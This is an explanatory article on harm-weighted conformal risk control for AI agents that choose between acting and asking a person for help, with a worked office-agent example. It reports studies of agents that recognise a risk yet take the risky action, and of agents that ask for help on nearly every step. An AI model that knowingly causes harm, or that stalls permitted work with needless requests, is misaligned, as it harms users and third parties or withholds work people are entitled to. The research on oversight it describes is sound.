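# Harm-weighted losses in conformal risk control for agents that choose between acting and asking for help

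## How calibration decides when an agent acts and when it asks

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as tapping buttons on a phone, sending payments or moving objects with a robot arm. Many agents run on large language models, which can produce confident output whether or not it is right. An agent that can ask a person for help before it acts therefore needs a rule for when to ask. To calibrate this rule, the developer collects past cases with known outcomes and sets a cutoff that keeps a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate.

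Conformal prediction, the statistical theory behind the rules described here, goes back to work that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. It is appealing because its guarantee holds for any model, good or bad. The standard form counts every error the same. A later extension, conformal risk control, limits an average loss, so a developer can give an emptied bank account more weight than a misplaced cup.

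### A score and a threshold

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for agents that operate a phone. An underlying model looks at the screen and proposes an action, such as a tap at a certain point. A second model gives that action a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more likely the action is to do harm. If the score is at most a threshold τ, the phone executes the action, so a larger τ gives the agent more autonomy. Otherwise, the system holds the action back, and a third model chooses whether to ask the user for confirmation, reconsider the step or abort.

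The score must depend on the proposed action, since a harmless "Cancel" button may be on the same screen as "Confirm Transfer". When Feng and colleagues gave their scorer the state of the phone without the action, the trade-off between autonomy and interruption got worse at every threshold they tried.

Nobody can choose τ just by looking at the scale, because a raw score of 0.1 need not mean a one-in-ten chance of harm. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, found that a small language model, before they fine-tuned it, gave high confidence to a wrong action on every planning question in their validation set. So the developer needs a calibration set: n past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. (If the model had trained on them, its scores there would look better than on new cases, and the threshold would come out too loose.)

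### The quantile rule

The simplest recipe is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present as the entry point to the field. Suppose each case has one right answer, and the model gives every possible answer a score that is larger the worse the answer fits. One minus the model's confidence will do. The developer looks up the score of the right answer in each of the n calibration cases, calls these scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, sorts them, and takes

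$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \dots, s_n,$$

where α is the error rate the developer will accept. In a new case, the answers that score at most $\hat q$ form the prediction set. If the right answer is missing from that set, the case is a miscoverage, and miscoverage happens with probability at most α.

The proof is a counting argument. With 400 calibration cases and α = 15%, the formula picks the 341st smallest score as the cutoff. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. It exceeds the cutoff only if it is in the top 60, which has a probability of 60/401, just under 15%. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gives bad scores to right answers, which raises $\hat q$ and makes the sets bigger.

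A new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases if they are all exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability may fail when a robot moves to a new kitchen after calibration, or when an agent's earlier actions change what it faces next.

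The 15% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over the new cases the source can produce. The miss rate may therefore differ between easy and hard cases, and between trivial and dangerous ones.

### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) turned this into a rule for when a robot should ask. Most of what follows comes from their method, KnowNo. Their running example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

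A language model first writes four different candidate actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The program shuffles the options, labels them with letters, asks the model which letter is correct, and records the probability the model gives to each letter. It uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole-sentence probabilities instead, the help rate rose from 79% to 100% in a simulated task with vague quantities ("a few blocks").

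The quantile rule then uses one minus the letter's probability as the score. If $\hat q$ is 0.85, every option with a confidence of at least 0.15 stays in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both stay. The robot acts if exactly one option is left and asks a person otherwise, so here it asks. The person picks the right option, or halts the robot if the right option is absent. Provided the person answers correctly, the robot's plan can fail only when the set has missed the right option, so a limit on miscoverage is also a limit on failure.

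Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with a single decision. They wanted the guarantee to hold for their particular calibration set, with 99% probability over the random draw of that set, so they calibrated to a stricter error rate than the one they guaranteed. With 400 cases, guaranteeing a 15% error rate requires calibrating to roughly 11%.

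In an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. It completed the task in 76%, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Without help, plans were correct in 62% of trials. A simpler method, which adds up the model's confidences until they pass a cutoff, needed help in 81% of trials to match the 87%. Across all their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that their method reduced help by 10 to 24%.

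These results are from 2023, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the planner, and the help rates depend more on that model than on the rule. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the plans still met the target, but the robot had to ask for help 86% of the time.

Much of the later work tries to reduce how often the agent asks for help while keeping the rule. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) had the model consult worked examples with explanations before it scored the options. On a kitchen benchmark with extra safety cases and GPT-4 Turbo as the planner, KnowNo asked for help in 77.5% of tasks and Introspective Planning in 63%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to avoid sets with more than one option, which cut requests for help from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps at a 95% target. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language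 Model* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplied the confidence in each option by a second score for whether the action is possible and safe in the scene. This removes the metal bowl from the set, and in real-world tests it cut requests for help by over a third at a 70% success rate.

Another change relaxes the requirement that the set contain exactly one option. *ENCP* (2026), a study of agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, lets the agent act when the set is no larger than a chosen size. One agent reached its goal in 71.2% of runs without help. It succeeded in 91.1% of runs when it asked only about sets of more than eight options, with an ask rate of 32.3%, and in 98.8% when it asked about every set of more than one, with an ask rate of 68.7%. The helper was a simulator that never gave a wrong answer, so the success rates with help are at the high end of what to expect.

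In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of options with a single uncertainty score, a prediction of how far the robot control model's next movement is from what an expert would do. The robot acts when the score is below a threshold and asks for an expert's action when it is above. The phone system uses the same arrangement, which suits agents with too many possible actions to list.

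### One error each

In the microwave example, suppose the model gives the metal bowl 0.8 and the plastic bowl 0.1, and only the metal bowl passes the cutoff. The robot then puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking, which counts as one miscoverage. If the robot is certain about the wrong shelf for a bag of crisps, that also counts as one miscoverage. In both cases the right answer has a poor score, and the quantile rule uses only that score, so it doesn't account for the fact that only the first mistake can start a fire.

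In KnowNo's kitchen experiments, Ren and colleagues drew instructions from seven types with equal probability. One type involved a potentially unsafe action, so it made up 14.3% of cases. An 85% success target allows 15% failures, so a planner could get every hazardous instruction wrong and everything else right, and still meet its target. Even the stricter 11% failure rate that the team aimed for would allow failures on about three quarters of the hazardous cases. Their results don't suggest the robot behaved this way, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

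Standard conformal prediction can fail to cover rare classes in practice. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a benchmark on data where one outcome is much rarer than the other, found that it covered the rare class less than 1% of the time on the most imbalanced datasets. Calibrating each class separately raised the rare class's coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. This fix works when the dangerous class has enough labelled cases.

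In tests by Liang and colleagues, choosing a robot planner by success rate would have favored one that took more unsafe actions. KnowNo's sets contained the right action in 84.5% of tasks, and the robot confidently chose an unsafe action in 1%. For an uncalibrated planner that worked from retrieved reasoning examples, the figures were 88% and 4%. With 200 test tasks, that is two unsafe actions against eight, too few to rank the methods.

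Demanding a lower miscoverage rate for everything would help, but the agent would ask more often. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a conventionally fine-tuned planner asked for help on 3.7% of steps at an 85% target and on 14.4% at a 96% target. The extra questions come wherever the model is unsure, even when a mistake would do little harm. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the relationship between coverage guarantees and what decision makers want "murky". The problem here is fairly specific, because calibration limits how often the prediction set misses the correct action, while the operator cares how much damage those misses cause.

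### Acting harmfully and asking needlessly

Miscoverage also counts errors with different outcomes as the same. When the right option is missing, the robot does the wrong thing if only one wrong option remains, but if several remain, it asks and the person stops it. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo acted alone in 22.5% of tasks and was wrong in 35.3% of those, or about 8% of all tasks. The right option was missing in 15.5% of all tasks, so about half of the misses led to a question with no right option rather than a wrong action.

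It is cleaner to start from what the agent does and what its own action would have caused:

| | The agent's own action would be harmless | The agent's own action would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Task proceeds | Harmful action |
| Agent asks | Unneeded help request | Person can prevent the harm |

Two of the four cells are errors, and Feng and colleagues calibrate directly on the first. A case counts against the limit only if the phone executes a harmful action. An action the system holds back counts as zero, whatever the user then does with it. Their version treats harm as all or nothing, so a wrongly granted permission counts as much as a wrong bank transfer unless someone adds harm weights.

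Harmful actions are worse than unneeded questions mainly because they can be harder to undo. Someone who gets an unneeded question answers it and loses a little time. A mistaken payment, a private photo sent to the wrong contact or a ruined microwave may be impossible to reverse, and the loss can fall on someone who never chose to use the agent. Harmful actions also vary enormously in how much damage they do, while one unneeded question wastes about as much time as another.

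Needless questions add up. KnowNo asked for help in 51.3% of the tasks that Liang and colleagues had made unambiguous, and a person who has to supervise half of the easy tasks may as well do them all. An agent can also satisfy any limit on harm by never acting. Before fine-tuning, the planner of Wang and colleagues asked at every step. It had perfect coverage but finished no mission by itself. Feng and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on harmful phone tasks, where GPT-5 without any safeguard had a harm rate of 0.4% but reached the goal in only 37.5% of cases. Their own system had a harm rate of 4.4% and reached the goal in 79.8% of cases.

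A limit on harm therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the thresholds that satisfy it. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that produces the fewest requests for help while keeping the failure rate within the limit. This treats all requests as equally burdensome and doesn't specify how to weigh a request against a harm, which an operator may later want to set explicitly.

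## Choosing what counts as harm and how much each harm weighs

An operator who wants a wrong bank transfer to count for more than a wrongly granted permission has to replace the yes-or-no harm label with a number. To do that, the operator must decide which events count as harm, what to compare them with, how bad each is relative to the others, and who judges each case. Calibration takes these decisions as given and keeps the average loss under the budget whatever the loss measures, so a careless choice produces a valid guarantee about the wrong quantity.

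The example from here on is an invented office agent that sends email, edits shared files, books meetings and pays invoices for a small company. A risk model scores each action before the agent takes it.

### The event that the loss counts

The harm-weighted loss of one case is

$$L(\tau) = w \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{score} \le \tau \text{ and the action is harmful}\}.$$

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The harm weight w is the harm's cost divided by B, the largest cost on the operator's scale, so w lies between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues use this formula with w = 1 for every harm.

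Suppose the office agent proposes to email a salary file to an outside address, with a risk score of 0.35 and a weight of 1. If the threshold τ is below 0.35, the agent asks and the loss is 0; otherwise it sends the email and the loss is 1. As τ rises, the loss for a case can increase once and never decreases. The calibration rule in the next section relies on this.

The agent doesn't need to know the harm weight w while it runs. *Taming Variability* (2025), a calibration method for language models, uses a loss of the same form, in which a gate on a score is multiplied by a label between 0 and 1 for how bad the output is. The label is needed only during calibration, so people can take days to assign it and use information that the agent never had.

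Asking has a loss of zero partly so that the loss on any action can never fall as τ rises. If asking had a loss of 0.05, the loss on a harmless action would drop from 0.05 to zero once τ was high enough for the agent to act. Some designs do penalize abstaining. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) gives it a loss of 1.0, because it counts as an answer that is always wrong. On one test of hallucination, abstaining was still the best fixed policy, with a loss of 1.000 against 1.085 for answering directly. That scoring suits a system that looks for the best response on average, but in a limit on harm, needless questions would count toward a total meant for damage. The operator can take the burden of questions into account later, when choosing among the thresholds that meet the limit.

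Setting the loss for asking to zero also assumes that the person stops the harm, but some employees will click "approve" out of habit. If they approve a harmful action with probability p, the loss is w when the agent acts and pw when it asks. Since p is at most 1, the loss still never falls as τ rises, but if p is above 0, no threshold can bring the average loss to zero. The office example assumes p is 0.

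The average runs over all proposed actions, including those the agent held back. On harmful phone tasks, Feng and colleagues' system had a harm rate of 4.4% across all steps and 5.3% across the steps the phone executed. The gap can be much wider for a cautious agent. If an agent acts alone on a tenth of its proposed actions and half of those cause harm, its harm rate is only 5%.

The operator also has to choose how much of an action counts as one event. An invoice payment has a recipient, an account number, an amount and a memo line. If the loss averages errors over all of these fields, it can stay within its limit while the recipient field alone exceeds its own. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem by calibrating separately for each role a field plays. The office example uses a cruder method, which treats each payment as one event and weights it by its worst error.

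### Harm compared with what a person would have done

Suppose the agent pays an invoice into an account that the supplier closed last year, and the bookkeeper would have copied the same account number from the same outdated list. The payment counts as harm in absolute terms, but not relative to what the bookkeeper would have done alone.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out the relative version for a different kind of system. A classifier narrows the possible labels for an image down to a prediction set, and a person must choose from that set. This can raise accuracy on average, but it also hurts someone who would have picked the right label if the classifier hadn't removed it. For each case they define counterfactual harm as the expected value of

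$$\max\{0,\ \mathbf{1}\{\text{person right alone}\} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{person right with the system}\}\}.$$

This loss is 1 if the system turns a right answer into a wrong one and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, cases where the system corrects a person's wrong answer don't offset cases where it misleads them.

Nobody can observe the same person answering the same case for the first time both with and without the system. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that a person who would pick the right label from a larger set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. Working alone is the same as choosing from the full set of labels, so a person who is right alone would also be right with the system whenever its narrower set includes the right label. The harm is 1 exactly when the person was right alone and the system's set omits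 the right label. The developer can count such cases from records of people working alone, before deploying the system.

No experiment can check that assumption, since it concerns what the same person would have done. A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that the probability of success doesn't fall when the set gets smaller but still contains the right label. Experiments can test this, but it gives only lower and upper bounds on the harm, which Straitouri and colleagues found are often far apart. In their main experiments, which used noisy photographs and relied on the stronger assumption, every system that narrowed the options did some counterfactual harm. When they set the limit on harm at 1%, the most accurate settings exceeded it.

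The relative loss for the office agent is w if the agent acts alone, its action does harm, and the employee would have avoided that harm. This loss needs a monotonicity assumption only when the agent asks, because the employee makes no decision when the agent acts alone. Setting the loss to zero when the agent asks assumes that seeing the agent's proposal doesn't lead the employee into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The company could test that assumption by showing the proposal to some employees and not to others.

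The relative loss can never be larger than the absolute one, so it gives the agent more freedom. It makes sense when the agent replaces an existing process and the operator wants to know how much harm the change adds. But it requires a record of what a person did on each calibration case, and it leaves out harm to outsiders that a person would also have caused. The supplier is short of money whether the agent or a bookkeeper miscopied the number. An agent can also repeat a bookkeeper's mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. The office example uses absolute harm for these reasons.

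Straitouri and colleagues count all wrong predictions as equally harmful and leave the weighting of different mistakes to future work.

### From severity levels to weights

Most published scales sort harms into ordered levels. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE. Logging the user out is LOW, because the consequence is minor, reversible and confined to that user. Posting the review or deleting the account is HIGH, the level for consequences that are significant or irreversible and may affect others. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) bases its levels on whether the environment provides a way to undo the action, whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own objects, and whether the action gives someone else standing access. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang,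 Androna and colleagues (2026) use a longer list that also includes how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on it, and whether anyone can step in before the action takes effect.

In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, two language models rated each hazard from 1 to 10, and the average rating placed it in one of four levels. Three people compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, and their majority agreed with the ordering in 93.3% of them. A third model agreed with the ordering in 84% of all pairs from different levels.

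This is decent evidence that people and models can rank harms, but it doesn't establish that a hazard rated 8 is twice as bad as one rated 4. If an operator used the ratings as weights, the worst hazard could never count for more than ten of the mildest. An average loss depends on these ratios, so the operator has to decide how many minor errors they would accept to avoid one irreversible error.

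In the office example, a minor error has a harm score of 1. For instance, the agent books a meeting at the wrong time, and someone spends a few minutes fixing it. A moderate error scores 10, such as an overwritten spreadsheet that takes a colleague most of an hour to rebuild. An irreversible error scores 100, such as a confidential file that reaches a customer. Dividing by the largest score gives weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. It doesn't matter whether a score of 1 stands for five minutes or five euros, because the division cancels the unit and leaves only the ratios, which determine the threshold.

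Suppose the company has 1,000 past actions with known outcomes. The agent's own action was harmless in 840 of them, a minor error in 100, a moderate error in 50 and an irreversible error in 10. The table shows the errors the agent would have made alone at four thresholds, and the average loss per action under three weightings.

| τ | Acts alone | Minor | Moderate | Irreversible | Costs 1, 5, 25 | Costs 1, 10, 100 | Costs 1, 10, 1,000 |
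|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.4 | 700 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 850 | 50 | 20 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 3.25 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 10.6 |

The company accepts an average cost of 0.5 per action, or half a minor error. With costs of 1, 10 and 100, the highest of these thresholds that fits is 0.4. If an irreversible error costs 1,000, only 0.2 fits, and the agent acts alone on 500 actions instead of 700. A single case makes the difference. The one irreversible error at τ = 0.4 accounts for 1,000 of the 1,080 cost units in that row. With the flatter costs of 1, 5 and 25, the agent could go up to 0.6. (These are plain averages. The calibration rule adds a correction for the size of the sample, and at a cost of 1,000 it would demand more than 1,000 cases before it allowed any threshold.)

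Raising the top cost B from 100 to 1,000 can easily make the agent less cautious if the operator doesn't also update the risk budget α, which is the accepted cost per action divided by B. At a top cost of 100, an accepted cost of 0.5 per action gives α = 0.005. If the operator raises the top cost to 1,000 and leaves α alone, the weights become 0.001, 0.01 and 1, and the average loss at τ = 0.6 falls from 0.0055 to 0.00325, which is within α. The agent would then act alone on 850 actions instead of 700, even though the company had decided that irreversible errors were ten times worse, because the accepted cost per action rose from 0.5 to 5 without anyone choosing it. The safe order is to fix the budget in cost units first, then divide both the costs and the budget by B.

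Nobody at the company can say whether 100 or 1,000 is the right weight. The best course is to write down a few plausible weightings before looking at the results, then report the threshold under each one alongside the raw counts for each severity level. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then redo the calculation. The exact weights matter little if the thresholds are close, but here they range from 0.2 to 0.6, so someone has to choose a weighting and defend it. Choosing one afterwards because it gives a convenient threshold would undermine the guarantee. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of when workplace agents should act and when they should ask, similarly uses an irreversibility tier to report a separate severity figure that doesn't change the main ranking of models.

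### Irreversible errors as a weight or as a rule

Even if irreversible errors have a weight of 1, the average loss can stay within its limit when some occur. The alternative is to require the agent to always ask before certain actions, whatever their risk score.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, developed a five-level scale of reversibility, from R0, for calls that only read data, to R4. An action belongs in R1 if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. This requires that a full record of that state exists, that the person or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. R2 allows a small leftover difference that the user accepts. Under their default rule, the agent asks before any action in R2 to R4, and unrecognised tool calls count as R4.

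Whether the office agent can undo an edit depends on the circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after another writer had changed it, they erased that writer's changes. Backups don't help with an email that a customer has already read.

A rule of this kind simplifies calibration. Actions on the list can't add to the loss, and if the rule caught every irreversible error, the largest remaining harm weight in the office example would be 10 instead of 100. But the agent would ask more questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, and a version of their rule that also tracks what the agent has read would have asked 1,904 times, on more than a fifth of the agents' tool calls. Many of those questions would be about harmless actions, because an irreversible action isn't always harmful. Nobody can unsend a routine confirmation email,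 for example, but it does no damage. Reversible actions can also do harm. A refund can reverse a wrong charge, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime.

For the office agent, a short list of actions, such as paying new recipients and sending files outside the company, seems better than a whole class. The loss should also keep the weight of 1, since some irreversible errors will come from actions that nobody thought to list.

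### Who judges harm, and from what evidence

Calculating the loss requires a label for every calibration case, including those where the earlier version of the agent asked for help and a person stopped it. Those cases have no outcome to look up, so someone has to judge what the action would have done.

Feng and colleagues allowed their labellers to use only what was available before the action: the user's goal, the screen and the proposed tap. This kept the risk model from learning from information it wouldn't have when making a prediction. Zheng and colleagues let annotators revise a label after they had seen what an action did. Both choices are reasonable, because outcomes must be kept out of a scorer's training, but the loss is meant to measure real harm, which is easier to judge in hindsight. Outcomes also depend on luck, though. If a customer deletes the confidential file unread, the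 label would be "harmless" for an action that usually does serious damage. Luck averages out over enough cases, but ten irreversible errors are too few for that, so the grades in the office example reflect what each action would normally lead to.

An agent's own model may miss harms when it labels records of the agent's runs. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on 328 risky situations from simulated agent runs. Every model recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases when asked about a short abstract description of the situation and the action. The models recognised it in 60% to 88% of cases when shown the actual record of the run. When placed in the same run just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. For GPT-4o the three figures were 99.7%, 81.1% and 9.1%.

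Every situation in the test was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two parts, and the test didn't measure false alarms. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, which probably makes the last figure lower than it would be on ordinary work. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the gap persists. *SEAM* (2026) reports that computer-use agents know about a harm and cause it anyway. Spotting the hazards in this benchmark requires combining two harmless-looking facts, such as an allergy and an ingredient.

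A model that can state the general rule that salary files shouldn't leave the company may still label a particular email that breaks it as harmless. A separate judge given the whole record does better at this than the agent does while acting. When Tang and colleagues added a second copy of the same model to check each proposed action, along with an abstract summary of the run, GPT-4o's share of safe runs rose from 9.1% to 72.3%.

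In 2026, Shang and colleagues measured how well model judges agree with people on whether an agent's action is safe. On 84 actions, three human annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.759). The most common verdict among five model judges matched the human label in 78.6% of cases, and in 97.4% of cases where all five agreed. An operator could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to people. The judges were given a written description of the risk to look for, which real office logs don't include, so agreement there may be lower.

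Raters agree less about reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their ratings with AI help, and one of them then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 matched the draft, while 67 came out higher and six lower. The review isn't independent evidence of accuracy, but where the ratings differed, the draft was usually more lenient. Judging when to step in is harder still. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied one rubric to the same 56 agent actions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them, with no action flagged by all three.

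By contrast, three frontier models all agreed on 95.3% of the act-or-ask labels in *SteerBench-Work*, and their majority label matched the benchmark's own in 97.2%. The benchmark's clear written cases probably explain much of the difference. An operator who wants consistent labels should spend time on the rubric and include examples of each level from their own logs.

### What a wrong label does to the guarantee

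Calibration limits the average loss computed from the labels. If the labels understate harm, the true average loss can exceed that limit, a danger that doesn't arise when they overstate it.

Random labeling mistakes tend to make the agent too cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method that removes false claims from image descriptions, withheld everything it had generated in 25% of responses. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random raised that share to 77% and lowered the measured error rate from 5.4% to under 0.1%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels reduced the share of questions the system answered from 85% to 8.5%, again without exceeding the risk budget.

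Severe harm is rare, so random labeling errors add far more cases of it than they hide. In the office example, at τ = 0.4, the agent acts alone on 673 harmless actions and makes one irreversible error. If 1% of the harmless labels flip to "irreversible", about seven false cases appear, and the average loss rises from 0.18 to about 0.85. At the same error rate, the one real case has a 1% chance of being mislabeled.

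*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that noisy labels usually make prediction sets conservative, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives how noisy labels can make the true coverage rise or fall, depending on the scores.

In practice, labelling mistakes about severe harm mostly understate it. For example, a reviewer might not notice that an email's recipient works for a competitor, so a disastrous email enters the calibration set labelled as harmless. The labelling procedure can introduce the same bias. In *WebGuard*, annotators marked every action on a page that they thought would change something, and all other actions were labelled SAFE by default, so any action they overlooked got the lowest harm label.

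Suppose reviewers mark two of the three irreversible errors at τ = 0.6 as harmless. The average cost there drops from 0.55 to 0.35, the threshold fits the budget of 0.5, and the company deploys an agent that is really over it. Two wrong labels in a thousand are enough. More generally, the true loss is the labelled loss plus whatever the labels missed, so

$$\text{true average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \text{average loss that the labels miss}.$$

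If the labels miss two irreversible errors per 1,000 actions at the chosen threshold, a budget of 0.005 becomes a real limit of 0.007.

The company can estimate the missing part by having a second person check a random sample of the actions labelled harmless that the agent would take alone. With 95% confidence, if that person finds no hidden disaster, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions checked. After 600 clean checks, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.5%, which is the whole budget. Reducing this allowance to a tenth of the budget takes about 6,000 clean checks. A precaution that needs less checking is to give every doubtful case the more severe of its possible labels. The agent then asks more questions, but the remaining labelling errors are more likely to overstate harm.

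## Setting the threshold so that average harm stays within a budget

Once the company has weights and labels, it uses its records to choose one threshold. The largest τ whose average loss on past cases fits the budget would tend to do slightly worse on new cases, because the company chose it to fit the budget on the old ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, conformal risk control (CRC), that corrects for this by adding a single term.

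### The rule

The developer lists some candidate thresholds and, on a calibration set of n labelled cases, takes

$$\hat\tau = \text{the largest } \tau \text{ for which } \frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $L_i(\tau)$ is the harm-weighted loss that case i would have had under threshold τ, and α is the risk budget. B is the largest loss that one case can have, which is 1 after the division that produced the weights. The n + 1 in the denominator counts the calibration cases and the new one. The new case's loss is unknown, so the rule assumes it is B. If no candidate threshold passes, the agent asks for help on every case, which has a loss of zero.

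A finite list of candidate thresholds ensures that a largest passing one exists. If τ could be any number, the passing values would approach the score of the next harmful calibration case without reaching it. An agent with τ set to exactly that score would act on that case, and average harm would exceed the budget. This matters when many actions share a score, as when a model rates risk in steps of 0.1. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by trying only scores that occur in their calibration set.

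The quantile rule of standard conformal prediction is a special case. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, then with 400 cases and α = 15% the condition is (misses + 1)/401 ≤ 0.15. That allows at most 59 misses, which puts the cutoff at the 341st smallest score, the same as the quantile formula gives.

### 999 actions from the office agent

The company studied its first 1,000 actions while it was deciding on the weights, so it labels 999 new actions for calibration. It keeps the weights at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and the budget at α = 0.005.

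| τ | Acts alone | Minor | Moderate | Irreversible | Sum of losses | (Sum + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00105 |
| 0.4 | 700 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6 | 850 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.0034 |
| 0.8 | 950 | 70 | 20 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.0077 |
| 1.0 | 999 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 14 | 0.015 |

The last column is at most 0.005 for the first three thresholds, so the company sets τ = 0.6. At that threshold, the agent would have acted alone on 850 of these actions and asked about 149. Multiplying the budget of 0.005 by the top cost of 100 gives the limit in the original units, 0.5 per action. *CHOIR* (2026), a method for predicting injury severity in car crashes, uses the same conversion for the cost of missed injury levels.

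If the company had instead counted every error equally and accepted a 10% error rate, it could have set τ = 0.8, where the agent makes 94 errors and (94 + 1)/1,000 is 9.5%. The agent would then have acted alone on 100 more actions than at τ = 0.6, the threshold the weighted rule gives, and made four irreversible errors instead of one. A plain error limit of 6% would also have given τ = 0.6, but the company would have had no reason to choose 6% over 10% without considering how much harm the errors do.

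The list of five candidates is coarse. The rule allows any threshold at which the losses add up to at most 4 (1,000 × 0.005, minus 1 for the new case), and at τ = 0.6 they total only 2.4. With a finer list, the company could set τ somewhat above 0.6, as long as the agent made at most one more irreversible error. A finer list doesn't weaken the guarantee, and the proof shows why.

### Why the bound holds

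The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the real threshold with an imagined one, τ*, which could be computed only if the new case's loss were known in advance. The threshold τ* is the largest candidate whose average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.

First, the real threshold is never above τ*. The new case's loss is at most B, so any candidate threshold that passes with B in the sum also passes with the true loss in its place. In the office example, the average over all 1,000 cases at τ = 0.6 is 0.0024 if the new action is harmless and 0.0034 if it is a disaster, and both are under 0.005.

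Second, the expected loss of the new case at τ* is at most α. The threshold τ* depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. If the cases are exchangeable, then given the n + 1 cases without their order, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at τ* is therefore their average loss at that threshold, which is at most α by the definition of τ*.

Third, the loss never falls as τ rises. The real threshold is at or below τ*, so the new case's loss there is no greater than at τ*, and its expected loss there is also at most α.

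In their proof for the phone system, Feng and colleagues skip the imagined threshold. They note that the average loss over all n + 1 cases at the real threshold is at most α, then treat the new case as a typical member of the n + 1. This is a mistake because the developer chose the threshold using only the other n. Their conclusion is still right because their loss never falls as τ rises, but their argument doesn't use that fact, so it would also "prove" the bound for losses where the bound is false.

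As with the quantile rule, the limit holds on average over calibration sets. One unlucky set can produce a threshold whose true average loss is above α, and an operator who wants protection from that needs a high-confidence method such as learn-then-test. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-detection model on 1,000 images, with a target of 10% missed tumour pixels, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of their data. The measured loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have ended above 10%.

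### How much of the budget goes unused

Assuming the worst about the new case makes the agent a little too cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the waste is small. Under some extra conditions,

$$\alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1} \;\le\; \text{expected loss of the new case} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

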